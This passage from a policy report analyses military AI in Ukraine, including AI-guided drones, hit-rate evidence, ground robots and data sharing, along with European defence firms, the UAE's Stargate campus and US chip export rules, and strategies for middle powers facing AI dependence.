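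The shop offers 46 AI products, and the armed forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI. Most need little compute because they train small models for narrow tasks, often starting from free software. One company, ZIR System, sells a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap that can detect vehicles and soldiers from a kilometre away. It trained its detection model on publicly available data.

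### Terminal guidance and hit rates

Ukrainian terminal guidance works much like the Russian kind, with software taking over once the pilot has marked a target. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200–300 metres. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing Le Monde, reports that a Ukrainian module called TFL-1 guides the drone over the last 400–500 metres, so the pilot can mark the target before the drone reaches the jammed area. Another system, VGI-9, can also hold a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone further out.

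It is uncertain how much autonomous navigation raises the hit rate. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) gives the highest estimate, an increase from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but the figure does not come from a controlled trial. CSIS also calls the improvement three- to fourfold, although a rise from 15% to 75%, the midpoints of its ranges, would be fivefold.

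Officials and developers were citing a hit rate of around 80% for drones using AI before there was much experience to support it. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official predicted that rate when most units managed 30–50% and new pilots as little as 10%, The Christian Science Monitor reported. By March 2025, developers were claiming 80%, but a National Guard drone commander described mixed results from his own tests (Euromaidan Press, *Forbes*, 2025).

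A better count exists for drones without AI. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months from late 2024, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% of the team's flights hit the intended target. When he included missions the team had turned down because it knew they would fail, the rate fell to 20–30%. A hit rate therefore means little unless readers know which missions it covers. No public trial seems to have compared similar crews attacking similar targets with and without AI guidance.

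In September 2025 Brave1's head of AI said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, Euromaidan Press (2025) reported. That share could fall even if AI guidance works very well. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, out of nearly 2 million in total. If guidance raised their hit rate from 15% to 75%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, which better Russian jamming could easily cancel out.

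AI guidance has spread since then. By November 2025 Ukraine had dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, although people in the industry said the software often still needed improvement (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes the jamming problem as largely solved and reports that larger drones with AI guidance have constantly attacked Russian supply convoys since the spring. Beskrestnov thought Ukraine did not yet use AI widely, but he may have meant only drones that search for targets themselves, like Russia's V2U, while Axe means drones that follow a target a person has chosen.

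Officially, a human always makes the final decision to attack. But the ministry's description of its training platform includes a drone that enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and then acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic allows an attack, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

### Ground robots

Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, according to *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. By late August the ministry had ordered more than 22,000 robots for the year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

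Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports that supply robots near Pokrovsk survived only two trips on average. The state pays about $340,000 in compensation for each soldier who dies, enough to buy and use about 35 robots, so commanders can accept heavy robot losses. Few of the robots are used in combat. In *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026), the manufacturer Tencore said that "a very small number" of its machines had combat roles, though combat missions were increasing every month.

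Most of these robots contain little AI. Operators drive them remotely, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun work on ground robots that navigate by themselves. The mission figures are good evidence that the army adopts new equipment quickly, but they show very little about autonomy.

### What Ukraine depends on

Losing Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, would probably harm Ukraine most. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Ukraine could not keep up its current pace of operations without commercial satellite services, and warns against relying on a single provider. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, which soon made it harder for Russian drones to attack Ukrainian supply lines, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction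 Campaign* (2026). Most Russian units with ground robots had to go back to radio control, and their robots now lose the signal in low ground. Ukraine would have no comparable replacement if SpaceX blocked its terminals too.

In March 2025 the US government used its own leverage over Ukraine: it stopped sharing intelligence for about a week and suspended access to commercial satellite pictures that Ukraine received through an American programme. Since 2023 Ukraine has allowed Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, which protects the system from Russian missiles but makes it depend on foreign hosts and the connections to them. Ukraine also chose software from Palantir, an American company that builds data systems for armies and intelligence services, for the Dataroom, a secure site where developers train AI on battlefield data.

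Ukrainian and Russian drones both need imported chips, but Ukraine can buy American ones legally. China restricts sales of drone parts to Ukraine. According to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, compared with around 38% in 2025.

### Combat data and the terms for sharing it

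Ukraine has a large and growing collection of labelled footage from a war between two modern armies, which none of the countries supporting it has. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million video frames in which people have marked tanks, guns, soldiers or drones. The United States also has combat data, but mostly from overhead surveillance of much weaker opponents. Russia is building a collection like Ukraine's from its own drone footage.

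In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, offered allies access to battlefield data, which they may use to train models but without taking the videos away. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) consider this a clever way to keep partners interested, because a country that leaves loses the new footage it needs to keep its models current. They concede that battlefield data loses value as fighting changes and that synthetic data is improving.

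The rule protects the videos better than it protects what a model learns from them. T-Bank got Qwen's mathematical ability without having Alibaba's training data, and an ally could similarly keep a model that recognises Russian tanks after losing access to the videos. Ukraine's bargaining power therefore depends on how quickly such models go out of date, and it would probably shrink soon after a ceasefire.

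Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs on 24 August 2026. In return it promised help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, a much vaguer commitment than the access it receives. One of the first projects uses buried fibre-optic cables as sensors to guard military bases, and another explores low-power AI chips, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that Britain may also use Avengers Labs data to help identify targets.

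Germany is getting Ukraine's Delta battle system, but without the combat data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced on 24 November that Germany had signed a letter of intent to use and help develop the software (*Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA*, 2026). The two governments still have to agree on the legal and technical terms. Allison's *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system* (2026) reports that other countries are waiting and that the first should receive the system in 2027.

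### Helsing, Mistral and the public buyers

Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021, is the best-known European company in military AI. Investors valued it at about €12 billion in June 2025, slightly more than Mistral's valuation that September. Its HX-2 electric attack drone has a range of up to 100 kilometres. Helsing says the drone can search for a target, recognise it again and attack it without a radio link, while a human remains responsible for critical decisions.

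Helsing has announced 6,000 HX-2 drones for Ukraine, after an earlier order for 4,000 of a simpler model. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that HX-2s had trouble taking off in front-line tests, that some lacked promised AI functions, and that Ukraine had not asked for more. Helsing rejected the criticism. There is no independent figure for the drone's hit rate, and new weapons often have early faults.

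A month later, German legislators approved a first order of attack drones from Helsing and its rival Stark, worth more than €500 million in total. The Financial Times had reported that Stark's drones missed their targets in all four attempts in 2025 trials with British and German forces. Germany may have been right to expect the drones to improve, but a Ukrainian unit spending its own points would probably have bought something else in the meantime.

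Mistral's defence work mainly involves language models. Under a framework agreement that the French armed forces ministry announced in January 2026, all French services and several public research bodies can use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The AI Act does not restrict purely military uses of such systems. France also has a classified supercomputer for military AI, but the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with the French operator Orange, using Nvidia chips.

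Britain has promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which it wants by 2027. The system would connect sensors and weapons across its forces, much as Delta does. Britain also relies heavily on Palantir, which received a defence contract worth about £240 million without competition in December 2025.

In 2025 NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. Maven combines intelligence from many sources, uses AI to pick out possible targets and helps staff plan. The purchase took only six months, and NATO got a mature product that works well with American forces, which supply much of the alliance's intelligence. But Maven serves headquarters, so it does not give a Dutch or Polish army company the support that Delta gives a Ukrainian one.

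EU defence funding comes with rules about foreign control. Under SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans, components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries may account for at most 35% of the cost of a product's components. For AI systems, the contractor must also be able to change the design without restrictions from a country outside that group. The 35% limit does little to keep out foreign chips, since a drone with €10,000 of components could carry a $500 Nvidia computer and stay far below it. The European Defence Fund, with roughly €7 billion for 2021–2027, pays for joint research, including on AI. The EU has also set aside €6 billion of a loan to Ukraine for drones.

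Private money has followed, with venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raising $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the 2024 total, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026). Bego thinks this boom could help smaller countries catch up in AI. It may well do so in drones and command software, but the total is less than one month of Amazon's capital spending in 2025.

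None of these systems is free of American suppliers. The table compares what would probably happen if those suppliers stopped deliveries and services.

| System | Who controls the software | Main American dependence | Likely effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Ukraine | Starlink | The map survives, but many front-line units lose video or connection |
| Ukrainian guided drones | Ukrainian companies | Some onboard chips | Existing drones work; new ones need other chips |
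| HX-2 | Helsing | Probably onboard chips | Much the same |
| Mistral's models in the French forces | France and Mistral | Nvidia chips | Models keep running; expansion slows |
| Maven at NATO | Palantir | The software itself | Updates and support end, and possibly use |

### Adoption-capacity theory and the Ukrainian case

Horowitz's theory predicts that a cheap innovation will spread widely unless it requires deep reorganisation. Ukraine fits the theory on cost, since civilian companies had already paid to develop the cameras, chips and free software, but it fits less neatly on reorganisation. The Ukrainian army had Delta for years and barely used it, then reorganised around it once Russian columns were approaching the capital. The theory largely treats organisational capital as something a military has before it adopts an innovation, but the war seems to have created much of Ukraine's.

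Russia uses ground robots much less than Ukraine despite being under some of the same war pressure, so that pressure cannot fully explain Ukraine's greater use of them. By 1 April 2026, open-source analysts had confirmed the loss of 207 Ukrainian ground robots and 71 Russian ones. According to The Insider, the head of a Russian research centre has admitted that commanders fear losing expensive equipment and find it easier to risk a soldier. Organisation therefore helps explain Russia's lower use, as do its loss of Starlink and the higher price of its robots.

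Ukraine's "Drone Line" programme illustrates the pattern FPRI describes, in which Russia copies and scales up Ukrainian ideas. At the end of 2024 Ukraine began reinforcing its front with five specialised drone regiments and brigades under that name. The next summer a Russian army borrowed the name for a different method, dividing 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors and assigning drone crews to each. Within months the whole Centre group of forces was using this method. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise contrasts Ukraine's hundreds of firms and volunteer groups with Russia's centralised production, but finds each country ahead in some areas.

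Ground robots and Delta show that copying can be slow when it depends on communications or on many units sharing information. CSIS found that an opponent can replicate drone hardware within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer. Ukraine's lead in any one drone is therefore likely to be short, and an ally that buys a Ukrainian design and keeps it for ten years will have a drone that Russia surpassed long before.

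Peacetime forces have had trouble matching this speed, even with far more money. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field several thousand drones between 2023 and 2025 but delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone crews using Delta destroyed large parts of NATO formations in simulation. A German brigade can install Delta, but it will not get daily combat footage, and its officers will still have to accept that a neighbouring unit may attack a target without asking headquarters.

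Ukraine's methods have worked at sea, but under particular conditions. Ukraine has almost no conventional navy, yet its uncrewed boats helped drive Russia's fleet out of Sevastopol, then struck ships at Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles away. But the Black Sea is small, and the Russian ships were often in known ports. Finding a fleet in the open Pacific would require much longer range and better sensors, which cost more. The Ukrainian model applies even less to air war because fighter aircraft take years to develop and cannot be replaced by the thousand. Ukraine still asks its partners for jets and ballistic missile defences.

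## The United Arab Emirates and its imported AI chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has far more money than Ukraine and has taken a different approach to AI. It is paying for enormous data centres at home, where American companies will use most of the American chips. In return, it hopes for better access to AI and more influence in Washington.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, almost as much as the 5.6 gigawatts the country's only nuclear plant can produce. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 is building the campus and will run it with several US companies. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirati president's brother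 and the country's national security adviser.

The first part is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. As of early December 2026, none of it was known to be working. G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, had just finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Under an earlier schedule, this capacity was due online in the third quarter.

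Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the two buildings will hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, about ten times as much compute as JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to be ready by January 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the planned minimum for all seven EU gigafactories. But the first two buildings took about 18 months, and Khazna was only beginning to mobilise for the next phase in December 2026, so mid-2028 seems more likely even if everything goes well.

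The Commerce Department says the campus's compute is reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies with very large cloud businesses, such as Amazon and Microsoft. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) cites reports of a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. American companies would get 400,000 of them and G42 the other 100,000.

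The Emirati share of ownership would therefore be a fifth. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI will use them, so Emirati users may get much less than a fifth of the computing power. Even so, a fifth of the first two buildings would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which for a country of about 11 million people is more per person than the EU has.

### From the Diffusion Rule to named recipients

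The UAE can fill these buildings with chips only if the US government allows it. Since 2023, American companies have needed a licence to export their best AI chips there, partly because the US government feared that China would get them.

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other states under US arms embargoes could get almost none. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier.

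Each middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents over two years without special arrangements. A company there that met strict security conditions could apply for up to about 320,000. An approved American cloud company could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. G42 might have filled its first two buildings under these limits, but the full Stargate cluster would have been about six times the company's own allowance.

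The rule also contained the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. These would have mattered in Abu Dhabi because OpenAI has to copy a model's weights to the computers that run it. Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May, the week Trump visited Abu Dhabi, his administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with other countries.

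The replacement has been a series of separate decisions.

| Date | Decision | Chips | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Approval for a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE | Not given | Limits on access and use, including by China |
| May 2025 | Preliminary US–UAE agreement | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year | Details left for later talks |
| November 2025 | Approval for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements |
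| November 2025 | Approval for Humain in Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s | The same |
| July 2026 | Licence-free access for named recipients in the UAE | No number set | G42's access expires in April 2027 |

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the November approvals in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's 35,000 chips, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, would provide roughly a third of the compute that Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings.

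The July rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), was much more generous. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, can now receive the best AI chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country, including state-owned corporations, still needs one. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) warns against press reports that the rule made such goods licence-free for the whole UAE.

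G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list too, but only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. The Commerce Department issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment and could narrow it in the same way, so the article goes too far in presenting American ownership as the only arrangement that would not need renewing.

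### Security conditions and ties with China

G42 once had close business links with China. It used Huawei equipment and held stakes in several Chinese technology companies, but gave these up around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement, with input from the US and Emirati governments, to keep Chinese entities away from Microsoft's technology. Microsoft can take disputes to arbitration in London instead of an Emirati court.

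That agreement covers only systems that Microsoft runs. For its own clusters, G42 has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department described it as already operational. G42 would own the chips in these clusters, but it has also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone is using the clusters in breach of US export rules.

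The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge, G42's ties had been severed. The country as a whole still has ties to China, though they are looser. Alibaba's cloud business announced a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, and one of the best-known Emirati models began as a Chinese one.

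### Emirati models

The UAE began training large models before it had much compute of its own. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. The institute trained it from scratch on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models, including several for Arabic.

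A G42 subsidiary and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence worked with the American chipmaker Cerebras to develop Jais, a model for Arabic and English. They trained the first version from scratch in 2023 but built some 2024 versions on Meta's Llama 2.

In September 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They said it matched much larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems had been in its training data and that the comparisons with other models were unfair. The developers used Qwen four months after the UAE promised to reduce its AI ties with China, though downloading published weights requires no dealings with Alibaba. In January 2026 the university released a second version, based on a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained itself.

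The UAE can therefore train respectable models without starting from a foreign base model, which most Russian companies no longer try to do. None of its models is at the frontier, and the new campus may not change this, since American companies will use most of the chips.

### What the host gains

The UAE does get local computing power from the arrangement. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the 1-gigawatt cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Ellison is selling the service, but the claim is plausible for a small country. It is less clear how much hosting the cluster adds, because Emiratis were already the world's heaviest users of generative AI before the first building opened, and they can rent American models from data centres elsewhere. A local site offers somewhat faster answers and lets the government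 keep sensitive data in the country.

Jobs are a weaker reason. Data centres employ many people during construction but few afterwards, and most workers in the UAE are foreigners anyway.

The UAE's largest gain from hosting may be influence in Washington, though the effect of hosting is hard to separate from that of everything else the UAE offers. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure, so it is paying for data centres in both countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives military reasons for the July upgrade, above all Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Hosting may have helped, but a country that only built a similar campus should not expect the same treatment.

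Some American politicians suspect that private deals played a part. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office. The Emirati investment firm MGX later used that business's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, and the July rule promises MGX a favourable review of its chip applications, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. Nobody has established improper conduct, and Helberg has denied that there was a bargain, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway.

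Hosting gives the UAE little control over the technology. The country cannot make the chips or replace them when they age. Chavez expects American companies to operate the core AI systems at Stargate UAE while G42 owns and runs the buildings, an arrangement he calls a hybrid form of sovereignty. A local data centre also doesn't guarantee access to the best models. The US order of June 2026 would have cut off Emirati users of Claude even if the model had been running in Abu Dhabi, because the order applied to foreigners wherever the computers were.

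In a serious quarrel with Washington, the UAE could seize the imported chips, which a country that only rents AI from abroad cannot do. It could then run Falcon or a Chinese open-weight model on them. But it would lose OpenAI's models, technical support and all future deliveries, so the threat of seizure gives it little leverage in ordinary disputes.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia is following a similar plan through Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund owns. Humain aims for more than 6 gigawatts, slightly more than the Emirati campus. It wants to operate many of its own systems, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300s. Amazon will run a separate zone, in which Amazon and Humain are investing over $5 billion.

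On paper, this gives Humain more operational control than the UAE will have over Stargate. But Humain's access to chips is less secure, because the July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia and the company still depended on licences. Saudi Arabia also has no public equivalent of the binding agreement between Microsoft and G42.

### The war with Iran

Gulf governments had promoted their countries to technology companies as safe places with plenty of energy and land. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces.

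Amazon reported in early March that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The Emirati region has three zones, and the attacks disabled much of two of them at once. Amazon's services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September.

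In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

The war also disrupted the region's energy industry. In early March, Qatar's state gas company, QatarEnergy, announced that it had stopped producing liquefied natural gas after attacks on its plants. The Abu Dhabi campus will rely partly on gas, and the UAE imports some of its gas from Qatar by pipeline, so the campus's energy supply is less secure than it looked in 2025. However, the construction delays so far cannot be traced to a shortage of power.

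Investment has continued. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that work on the Abu Dhabi campus had continued after measures to protect the workers, and that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. G42 told Reuters that the campus was progressing as planned. G42 has a reason to reassure investors, but the two finished buildings are solid evidence that the war did not stop the project.

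Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for a single data-centre campus, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said only that it kept the project's details under review.

### Shared computing within range of an enemy

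A large data centre is easy to find and cannot move. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first two buildings, with their chips, at $7.6 billion, while an attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. One drone would not destroy either building, but the damage to Amazon's sites shows that a few drones can put a data centre out of service for months.

Spreading the sites out would limit the damage from any one attack, but it would help less against a long campaign, because the whole country is within range of Iran. The mountains in the north and east are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so any protection there would come from the rock rather than distance. Dispersal would also complicate training, because chips that train a large model together need very fast connections, which are easiest to provide on one site. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among several sites, so a scattered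 network would be better suited to serving the campus's regional customers than to training frontier models.

The Commerce Department advertises the campus as a base for serving everyone within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half the world's population. A bank in Mumbai that relied on it could lose service because of a war that did not involve India. The provider could move the bank's work only if it had spare chips in another country and Indian law let the data go there. A country that rents computing power from the Gulf therefore depends on both US permission and the Gulf's air defences.

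Military customers would add to the danger. Under the laws of war, a data centre can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Putting the armed forces' data in separate mountain sites would help keep civilian data centres from becoming lawful targets, but an enemy may not know or care which sites hold military data.

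The involvement of American companies may not protect the campus from attack. It did not protect Amazon in March, when Iran was retaliating for air strikes and American property in the Gulf was much easier to reach than the United States itself. The campus's first two buildings will hold about 1% of the compute that the world had in May 2026. The American AI industry could absorb their loss fairly easily, but the UAE would lose a large part of its compute.

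## What middle powers can do about dependence

The UAE is using its money and energy to build closer ties with the American AI industry, but few countries have as much of either. Other middle powers, meaning states with significant economic or military weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI, have to choose more carefully. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. Which approach makes sense depends largely on how AI develops.

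### Four possible worlds

In October 2026 Winter-Levy and colleagues reduced that uncertainty to two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. They call the combination of fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. The names they give the other three worlds suggest this arrangement:

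| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World: hold something the leader needs | Transform or Die: reorganise the economy around AI quickly |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access: bargain for a place in the favoured tier | Adopt for Advantage: spread cheap AI more widely than rivals do |

In Chokepoint World, more compute keeps producing large gains, laboratories learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. One company or a small group then has systems nobody else can copy, and the US government has the motive and the means to restrict access to them. Other countries need leverage, so that cutting them off would also hurt the United States. If progress were slower, the best models would still be scarce, but governments would have years to negotiate for access.

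When the gap is small, almost any country can get a good model, and the winners are those that use it well. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, and Dean Ball make this case for adoption in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If progress is slow, this is close to Ding's argument about general-purpose technologies. If it is fast, the strategy is the same but more painful, because jobs may disappear faster than schools and welfare systems can adjust.

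The gap in test scores between the best models and the cheap ones equals the number of points the best models gain each month times the number of months the cheap ones trail. With a lag of seven months, the gap is 7 points if the best models gain one point a month and 21 if they gain three. Faster progress can therefore widen the gap even if open-weight developers fall no further behind in months.

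AI is currently advancing fast. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, and two months later it released a newer model to everyone, with safeguards. The gap between leading and open models is harder to judge. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) says that open models tend to catch up within months, which he calls a "rubber-band dynamic". He sees this as the main reason second-tier states can still get advanced AI, but adds that it may not last if companies learn to protect their models from copying.

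Which world a country faces probably depends on what it uses AI for. For office work, where a slightly older model is good enough, most countries are already in something like Transform or Die. In cybersecurity, Washington acted in June as if countries were already in Chokepoint World. A government has to prepare for both. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend strategies that work in several worlds, and they consider supply-chain leverage valuable in almost all of them.

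### National models in South Korea and India

South Korea has the most systematic programme for national models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams of companies for its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, with about ₩530 billion ($390 million) of support. It asked for models with at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones and planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because one component of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The same model would probably have qualified as "national" under Russia's new law.

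Korea's results are good for the money spent, which is roughly what Amazon invested on an average day in 2025. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The Korean science ministry counted eight notable models from Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings still ranks the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones.

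Hardware is a bigger problem for South Korea, which has 0.4% of the world's AI compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a large data centre there takes about 40 months to go from approval to running its first chips, compared with 34 in Britain and 24 in the United States. They calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and several companies. These will help a lot, but Korean-made models will still run on American processors.

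India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with ₹104 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years for subsidised computing, models and training. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model. Sarvam's first notable release after that was an adapted Mistral model. In February 2026 it presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. They are useful for Indian languages, which foreign developers have often neglected, but not close to the frontier.

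A national model fits none of the four worlds well. If the gap is small, a country can get most of the benefit by adapting a free model, as T-Bank did in Russia. If the gap is large, a national model built on a budget like India's will be too weak to replace what the country has lost. It is mainly useful as insurance in case Alibaba and others stop publishing weights, and as training for the engineers the country would then need. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on closed ones, but still a form of dependence.

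### When a chokepoint gives leverage

A chokepoint gives a country leverage only if the other side can't quickly find a substitute and would suffer more from a cut-off than it could inflict in return. Japan found this out in July 2019, when it restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean companies found other suppliers, and their government paid for domestic production. The Korean factories kept running, while some Japanese suppliers lost business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

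The time it takes to replace a supplier can matter more than how advanced its product is. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers could not test and approve them fast enough, and some had to cut production within weeks. The Netherlands suspended its order in November.

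ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, is much harder to replace. Its best machines use extreme ultraviolet lithography, which took about two decades to develop for mass production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced working chips.

The Netherlands would find it difficult to use this position against Washington, however. Machines already in factories would keep working for some time, so a Dutch embargo would reduce the supply of new AI chips only after months or years, whereas the June order took effect within hours. Withdrawing maintenance would work faster. Either measure would first hurt TSMC in Taiwan and the Korean chipmakers, which are not part of the dispute. ASML also makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, and US export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies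 make with American technology. So far the United States has used this chokepoint more than the Netherlands has. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019.

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls restrictions on ASML's machines an appealing "desperation move" that might not serve Dutch or European interests. That seems right about an actual embargo, but the possibility of one may still be useful, because an American official considering a long cut-off has to take it into account.

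South Korea's chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of the world's supply in mid-2025. The American company Micron made most of the rest, but it would need years to build enough factories to replace the Korean supply. Until then, a Korean embargo would hold back nearly every maker of advanced AI chips.

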